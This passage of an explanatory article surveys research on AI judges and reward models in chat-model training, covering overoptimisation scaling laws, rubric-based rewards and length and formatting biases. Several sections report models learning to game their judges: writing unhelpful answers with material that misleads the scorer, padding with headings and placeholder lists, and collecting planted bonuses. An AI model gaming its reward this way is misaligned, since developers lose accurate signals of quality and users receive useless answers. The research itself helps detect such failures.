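Yuan and colleagues blindly rated responses to 50 of these prompts, chosen at random, with a majority vote of three raters on each pair. Their ratings put the versions in the same order as GPT-4's did, so the improvement is unlikely to have been entirely specific to GPT-4.

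The ratings are a poor measure of the size of the improvement, however, because with 50 prompts a win rate is uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way. A true human win rate of 62% would be hard to tell apart from the 76% from GPT-4's judgments, even though it would represent less than half of the gain on the Arena scale. The raters also knew what the project was trying to achieve, and may have shared ideas about what a good answer looks like. Yuan and colleagues write that using one language model for the reward and another for the evaluation may need a deeper analysis than they provided.

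Human raters showed much larger gains in Google's experiments than they did for the released models discussed earlier. A 74% win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 180 points, compared with 20 for Nemotron-70B. The main reason is probably the difference in starting models, since Google's small PaLM 2 model had not gone through reinforcement learning before. Google's evaluators also had to rank answers without ties, and they judged one narrow task at a time.

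### Nine reward models, one starting model

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues changed only the reward model and let Arena visitors judge the resulting chat models. They started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and had it write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Arena users. Each of nine reward models scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly chosen lower rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. The team then used DPO to train a separate version of the chat model on each reward model's pairs.

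For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors then compared the tuned models, the starting model and two other Llama models only with one another. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes between other models. It shows how often the reward model picked the same winner as the voter, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Arena score after tuning | Change from start | Change with style control | Agreement with voters |
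|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 | +32 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 | +26 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 | +24 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 | +20 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 | +8 | 60.6% |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 | −6 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 | −7 | 56.6% |
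| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 | −7 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 | −7 | 59.3% |

Arena scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way, and differences between two scores by about 14. The first four reward models therefore produced clear improvements. ArmoRM, which also labelled the training data for Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, probably produced a small one. The last four models scored slightly below the starting model, but the drops are well within the margin of error, which suggests that people saw no gain.

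The best result means that people would choose the tuned model over the starting model about 55% of the time. With the best reward model, one short round of DPO closed three-quarters of the 50-point gap between the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 70-billion one in the same votes. Most of the improvement remains after controlling for style, so voters weren't simply rewarding length and formatting.

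All nine were popular, recent reward models with high scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the human ratings of the tuned models, so a developer who chose among these nine by RewardBench score would have tended to get a worse chat model. But nine data points are very few, and the range of scores is narrow because the researchers chose models that already scored well. Any correlation is therefore unreliable, and I would not read this one as proof that RewardBench is misleading in general.

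The team also looked for measures that did predict the human results. The best was agreement with individual votes, shown in the table's last column. How well a reward model reproduced the Arena ranking of 20 chat models was almost useless as a predictor. The most striking example is Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. It agreed with voters on only 56.6% of individual pairs, less than the 59.8% from always picking the longer answer, and tuning with it didn't help.

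A judge can be excellent at ranking chat models, as measured by the leaderboard correlations in the previous section, and still be a poor source of training preferences. Ranking only requires the judge to be right on average over thousands of answers, so errors on individual answers mostly cancel out. In training, the model learns from each of the judge's choices, including the wrong ones.

Agreement with voters is also an imperfect guide. OffsetBias matched voters' choices less often than simply picking the longer answer did, but still produced a gain of 22 points. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's performance on its weakest category of prompts was often more informative than its average performance, perhaps because a chat model can exploit any area where its reward model is unreliable.

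One limit of the experiment as evidence about AI judges is that it used reward models rather than prompted LLM judges. On the same set of votes, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with Arena-Hard's instructions, agreed with voters 67.7% and 67.3% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the nine reward models. This suggests they would have been good sources of preference data, but the team didn't train a chat model on their choices.

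Second, the DPO training was offline. The reward models chose only among answers that the starting model had written, as in the best-of-16 example, and never scored new answers from the chat model during training. This leaves much less room for overoptimisation than PPO or repeated rounds of training would. Even so, four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that people could detect. The tuned models have human ratings but no published AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard scores, so it is unclear whether an AI judge would also have found no improvement in those four cases.

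## Training experiments rated by a second AI judge

Human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage of a training run, so experiments with human raters mostly compare finished models. To follow a model throughout training, researchers often replace the human raters with a gold judge, a stronger AI judge whose ratings they treat as correct. The gold judge labels some answers, and a smaller judge learns from those labels and supplies the training reward. The researchers then score each version of the chat model with both judges. If both scores rise, the model is improving by the gold judge's standards. If the smaller judge's score rises while the gold judge's score falls, the model is exploiting mistakes that the smaller judge makes and the gold judge doesn't.

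### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a chat model against each one using PPO or best-of-n sampling.

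The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's answers have moved from the starting model's. α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the distance d at which the score peaks and the gain at that point. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more preference data also helped.

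Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed judge errors, like those in the best-of-16 example, can't make the gold score fall. They think it fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help much. It made the gold score level off sooner on the same curve, much as stopping early would.

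*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about a quarter.

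The design measures how far a model departs from the gold judge's preferences, so it cannot detect a difference between those preferences and what people want. Gao and colleagues stated this limitation themselves. It was only a caveat in their experiment, but it mattered a great deal in a larger one from 2026.

### A gold score that rose for the wrong reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores.

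Some of the small judges were trained to give a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. They were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for matching the scores. Reasoning judges take much more compute to run, so the largest had 8 billion parameters.

The team used each judge as the reward for training three already post-trained chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct). The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and both judges scored the models on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

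Training against the non-reasoning judges reproduced the result Gao and colleagues had found. Most of the chat models eventually got the maximum reward of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but gold scores still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths the team tried.

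With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the chat models also got nearly the maximum reward, but this time their gold scores kept rising. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. By the experiment's standards, this was a success because the gold score rose along with the training reward.

When the team read the answers, they found that a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was no longer doing what users asked. It had learned to write unhelpful answers containing material that misled the judge into giving a high score, and it did so consistently in the more than 100 answers they checked. The gold judge's instructions already told it to mark down any answer crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

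The same model also did well on Arena-Hard v2.0, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the judge. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, did better. The scores below include style control.

| | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
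| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5% | 47.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 therefore outscored Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. The benchmark used a different judge and different prompts from those used in training, and for the first model a different scoring method, so the misleading answers weren't tailored to one judge. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the pairwise model's scores from 99.2% and 97.2%, but they remained close to o3's. Neither length nor formatting was the main problem.

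People can also build such answers deliberately. In 2024, researchers showed that a "model" giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the chat model instead found the misleading answers through trial and error because they earned a higher reward.

The experiment had no human ratings, but none are needed to see that an answer that ignores the request is useless. The result is weaker because the models that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach comparable Arena-Hard scores. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether another company's judge would have rewarded the same answers.

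### Similar agreement, very different training results

Before training any chat models, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of ordinary answers. Alpha is shown here on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of the chat models |
|---|---|---|
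| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.7 | Also fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without learning from the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Also fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Very high by the end |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Very high by the end |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the chat models trained with these two judges ended up with gold scores at opposite extremes. A developer choosing between the judges by agreement would have learned almost nothing about how training would turn out. The agreement test uses answers from ordinary models, but a chat model in training moves towards the kinds of answer its judge overrates, which may be very rare in the test set.

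The contrast probably comes from which mistakes each judge shared with the gold judge. A judge that learned only the scores would make mistakes of its own, and a chat model that exploited them would lose points with the gold judge. A judge that learned to reason like the gold judge would make fewer mistakes of its own, so the chat model would mainly exploit mistakes that both judges made. The third row of the table supports this explanation, since reasoning wasn't enough without the gold judge's reasoning to copy. Judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens before scoring also led to higher gold scores than judges that reasoned for about 200 or 43.

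If this is right, copying the gold judge more closely makes a training judge better only to the extent that the gold judge is reliable. Closer copying also makes the gold score less useful as a check, because the two judges are more likely to be wrong about the same answers.

Using several judges would help only if their errors differ. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined which of a judge's errors a chat model picks up in training. The model picked up consistent errors, in which the judge doubted a whole kind of correct answer, and then refused to give answers of that kind even when it knew them. When the judges on a jury shared the doubt, combining their verdicts did not remove it.

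There is also some evidence that judges from different model families share errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems with a judge that had no answer key. The judge passed more and more answers while the models' accuracy stayed flat, and the errors carried over to judges from other families.

### Rubrics make judging easier, but can leave things out

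Rubric-based training, a popular response to unreliable judges, gives them a more specific task. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects". The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. The training judges were the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The gold measure was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different company. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

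Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the model had just started getting credit for were judged unmet by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% without growing. A typical judging mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the kinds of mistakes were much the same.

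In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score it every 20 steps on prompts from different benchmarks. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical requests with criteria written by physicians, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late answers consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about organisation but contained very little information.

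The two papers share one author, and both teams include researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, so the papers are not fully independent. Their agreement is still useful because they used different starting models and gold judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues' more surprising result came from training on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b, the better of their two judges. The three panel models chose the tuned model's answers over the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the starting model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole, without the rubrics.

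The judges' more detailed ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain the reversal. The tuned model's answers were rated more complete (by 1.07 points), but less concise (by 2.91), less relevant (by 1.10) and less accurate (by 0.85). About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. A model could therefore raise its rubric score by adding claims, some of them false, even if the judge applied every criterion correctly.

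AI judges preferred the starting model here, which is the equivalent of people finding a tuned model worse than the original. The result would be more convincing with human raters. The researchers did check the panel against medical and scientific experts, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But that check covered individual criteria rather than overall preferences. Each set-up also had only one training run.

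Making the reward less predictable helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut worked every time. Over the same 600 steps on science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out and 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were similar, at 69.8% and 67.5%. A developer with a better judge to detect the peak could therefore have gotten most of the benefit by stopping training there.

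### Which mistakes training finds

Every judge makes some mistakes, and a chat model exploits only a few. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies which ones by adding mistakes on purpose. The training reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of itself. The researchers used the judge's score without the bonus as the gold measure.

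The researchers tested four features on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health advice. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers, because training then reinforced the two together. In the other two combinations, the model never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect that it rarely produced the feature, so training had little to reinforce.

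Arena-Hard didn't reliably show the damage. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the starting model's score on a test of following instructions from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the starting model 10.3. That difference is surely noise, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed a substantial loss of ability.

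Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned the idea about rare features into a prediction. A mistake can affect training only if the chat model produces the relevant kind of answer and the judge accepts it. They multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers of that kind × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 4% are of one bad kind and the judge accepts 30% of those, it rewards about 3.1 of them per step. If only 0.3% are of another bad kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, it rewards about 0.7 per step. The judge is much worse at rejecting the second kind, but training should find the first weakness sooner because it is rewarded more often.

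To test this, the researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer to maths problems, each at a controlled rate. They then trained it with seven judges, which compared its answers with the correct ones. The model began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of answer it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that kind in only six of the 12 runs, and the rate at which the model produced each kind did so in two. In six further runs, each designed so that exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions, the prediction based on exposure was correct every time.

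The experiment adds to the evidence that a judge's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to whether it will be exploited in training. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, yet the chat model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate, but exploitation began in just one of its three runs. The fine-tuned judge marked real attempts more accurately but was also more likely to accept certain worthless ones.

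Exploitation happened only on hard problems. GRPO rewards an answer for doing better than others in its group, so an accepted answer counts for more when the judge accepts few of them. With groups of eight, its weight is

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

where q is the share of answers the judge accepts. On the hard problems q was about 0.2, which gives a weight of 1.9. On the easy ones it was about 0.64, which gives 0.7. When a model can't solve a problem, misleading the judge may be the only way it ever gets a reward.

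### How much training it takes

These experiments show that training can produce answers that several AI judges reward but no user would want. Because they were designed to expose such failures, we can't use them to estimate how common the failures are in ordinary post-training. Several details suggest that short runs are much safer.

Before Lyu and colleagues taught their model any bad habits, only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers were of the 14 worthless kinds. At that rate, a 300-step run would produce about eight. In the runs where exploitation began, the model had first received between 234 and 804 rewards for the answers it went on to exploit. The model didn't exploit the judge in three comparison runs without the bad habits. A larger model on more open-ended tasks might have other bad habits that the researchers didn't look for, so these figures only show that the 14 kinds they tested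 were too rare for this model to learn to exploit.

Liu and colleagues didn't plant any misleading answers, but they trained for much longer. Their 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the reasoning judge. Training took roughly 7,700 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 13 for Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO. The SimPO model was also trained offline, which left it less room to exploit a judge. Models like it probably fall short in human votes for a milder reason, such as a judge that overrates certain styles. Companies that run reinforcement learning with an AI judge for weeks have more reason to worry about the failures described here.

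Monitoring would catch some of these failures. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the training judge's own score gave no useful warning, because with the weak judge it kept rising almost to the end. The researchers did get a useful signal by measuring how closely the model's normal answers resembled the ones it wrote when shown the rubric, which costs less than using a panel of frontier models. Within each run, this similarity had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them.

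Reading the answers is simpler still. The Llama model that beat Gemini 2.5 at creative writing misled its judge so consistently that anyone who read ten of its answers would have noticed. Readers would have a much harder time catching the medical answers that grew longer and slightly less accurate, because they would need to know enough medicine to spot the false claims.

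## Length and formatting preferences that judges share with people

Preference tuning usually makes a chat model's answers longer and more heavily formatted, and AI judges tend to reward both changes. People like long, tidy answers too, so this isn't the clear case of overfitting that critics often take it to be. A gain from style is overfitting to the judge only to the extent that the judge rewards the style more than people do.

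Suppose extra bold text raises a model's odds of winning by 40% with an AI judge and by 10% with people. On the Arena scale, those are gains of about 58 and 17 points. Roughly 40 of the judge's points are overfitting, and the other 17 reflect an improvement people would confirm. To separate the two, researchers have to measure the same preference in judges and in people. The best-known style corrections instead subtract the estimated effect of style from the scores.

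### How a small preference becomes a large one

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) used DPO to tune a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, both labelled by people. The preferred answers were 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries, but the tuned models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The less training constrained a model to stay close to its starting point, the longer its answers became.

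No AI judge supplied these labels, so growing length doesn't by itself show that a model has learned an AI judge's preferences. It is still a risk, because people who slightly prefer a 5% longer answer may not want one twice as long. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were fairly short, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were already long. A judge whose preference for length doesn't level off like this could agree with people about ordinary answers and still overrate a heavily tuned model.

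Park and colleagues' remedy is an extra term inside DPO's logistic function:

−log σ( usual DPO term + α · [ length(preferred) − length(rejected) ] )

The extra term lowers the initial loss on pairs where the preferred answer is longer, so the model learns less from them and more from pairs where the shorter answer won. With GPT-4 as judge, this improved win rates by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries over ordinary DPO models with equally long answers. Much of the benefit of tuning apparently didn't depend on the extra length.

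Training can increase the use of formatting in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data without bold text or lists, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold over plain versions of the same answer rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Chat models tuned against reward models with such biases used more bold text and lists, especially when training was online.

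The same team found that the top models on AlpacaEval used bold text, lists and exclamation marks heavily. It then ranked eight well-known models on AlpacaEval's prompts with two reward models, an ordinary one and one trained to ignore bold text and lists. With the second, the four Llama-based models fell by one to three places, and the Claude and GPT-4 models rose. A tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 still finished above GPT-4 Turbo, so formatting didn't explain its whole score. But the reward model was also built on Llama and may have favoured other Llama-based models.

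### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Length control estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ( m + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + d )

Here m is the model's strength relative to the reference, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh flattens out, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The regression fits φ separately for each model to measure how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on that model's answers. To get the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 prompts.

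For example, suppose a model has m = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and the prompt has d = 0. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the length term adds 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61. The total is then 0.21, which gives a predicted 55% chance of winning. At equal length, the length term is zero, so the total is −0.4 and the predicted chance is 40%. In this regression, the model's apparent advantage over the reference comes from its longer answer.

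The length correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when prompted to be concise to 64.3% when prompted to be detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places on the leaderboard. Snorkel's and Contextual's tuned models each fell eight places.

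The correction also has a weakness. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the reference, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the original rate. The improvement in AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena is also not conclusive (p = 0.07).

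### How Chatbot Arena corrects for style

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a similar correction for human votes. It adds four style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The z terms compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS first calculates each term as (A − B) / (A + B), so a 20-token difference matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but hardly at all between 500 and 520. It then standardises the values. The β terms, the models' strengths after adjusting for style, become the new scores. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, each γ is the same for every model.

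LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length is therefore equivalent to 43 Arena points, which gives an answer a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The length boost is nearly twice the 24 points that Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO gained from tuning. The formatting features were worth about 5 points or less each.

| | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
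|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |
| Athene-70B | 16, 17 | 11, 7 |

The correction helped explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But style doesn't account for every tuned model's position. Athene-70B hardly moved overall and rose on hard prompts, while Nemotron-70B later dropped from 9th to 26th.

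In 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the list. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the model to insult them.

### Do judges like these features more than people do?

AlpacaEval's correction describes only the judge's preferences, while Arena's describes only the voters'. Zhang and colleagues studied both by comparing the answers that Arena voters and GPT-4 chose with the ones they rejected. For each formatting feature, they also showed GPT-4 Turbo 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had the feature. The last column gives its preference for the version with the feature.

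| | Arena voters: chosen, rejected | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval: chosen, rejected | GPT-4 Turbo on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words, 160 words | 325 words, 239 words | – |
| Contains bold text | 7.6%, 4.5% | 42.8%, 16.8% | 89.5% |
| Contains a list | 38.8%, 31.7% | 61.7%, 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Contains emoji | 0.73%, 0.62% | 1.99%, 1.40% | 86.8% |

GPT-4 appears to favor length and bold text more than people do, and to favor lists about as much in relative terms. But the AlpacaEval column is hard to interpret because every comparison included one of GPT-4's own answers. If those answers use a lot of bold text and usually win for other reasons, the judge will appear to favor bold text even if it ignores formatting. The matched pairs avoid this problem and leave little doubt that GPT-4 Turbo favors all three kinds of formatting, but no people rated those pairs.

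In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik and one volunteer compared only 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had the same content, once in plain prose and once with headings, bullets and bold text. The two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 97% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 83%, Llama 3.3 70B in 73% and GPT-4o in 53%. The judges could also declare a tie, which the two people never did. Without ties, Llama's figure rises to 96% and GPT-4o's to 57%, the same as the human figure. The human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between the people and the other four judges.

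Formatting sometimes matters to people too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models they tested favoured answers rewritten as lists about as often as people did. Prompted LLM judges disagreed with people most about wordy and vague answers. These judges also chose flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who corrects only for length and markdown would miss the difference over flattery.

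The largest direct comparison uses real Arena votes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, had six judges assess the answers to 5,000 Arena prompts. They modelled each judge's score as

judge score = β · human preference + γ · features of the answers

A positive γ means that the judge favors a feature more than human preference would predict, and a negative γ means that it favors the feature less. For bold text, γ was positive for all six judges, from 0.25 for GPT-4.1 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B. Beyond the effect predicted from human preference, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text therefore raised the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing an answer by 28% and more than doubled the odds for Llama.

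All six judges gave long answers less credit than Arena voters did, with γ for length ranging from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, showed the same pattern. This contradicts the usual account of length bias. It is also more direct evidence than the correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rankings, because the judges and voters assessed the same answers. On technical prompts, none of the differences was statistically significant, though the sample was smaller.

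Part of the conflict may come from what makes an answer long. In ordinary Arena answers, extra length often adds information, which visitors may value more than judges do. Soumik instead tested padding, using a model to expand short answers to nearly three times their length. Two of the Gemini judges and Llama favoured the expanded versions, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones. No people rated those pairs, so we don't know which judge was closest to human taste.

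The evidence that judges overrate bold text is therefore fairly good. The evidence is mixed for lists, and for length it depends on the judge and the kind of length. There is little human evidence on emoji because they are rare. In the Compar:IA votes, a one-standard-deviation advantage in emoji was associated with only 3.3% higher odds of winning, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 Turbo's preference for emoji in 87% of matched pairs.

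Length also can't easily explain the shortfalls of Nemotron-70B and the SimPO model. Their AlpacaEval gains were already corrected for length, while their much smaller gains with voters still included any credit for longer answers. Unless the correction missed much of the effect of length, the judge must have been rewarding something else, such as bold text, tone or better answers to everyday prompts.

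### Llama 4 Maverick and tuning for human votes

Developers can also tune models for people's votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it submitted a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental to Chatbot Arena. This was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

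The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that the submission was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons, in which the model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When Arena then tested the released version, it scored below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* gives its rank as 32nd.

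Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that ranked near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The voters were people, and they preferred the experimental version's answers, so this wasn't overfitting to an AI judge. But a preference in a quick, anonymous comparison can differ from what someone wants after using a model for a week. If it does, a model can overfit to Arena voting much as it can to GPT-4. The 30-place gap doesn't measure that overfitting, because Meta hasn't documented exactly how the two versions differed and nobody has published a comparison of them in everyday use. The gap does mean that a rise in human votes can overstate an improvement, particularly when the developer has tuned for those votes.

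### Does style crowd out substance?

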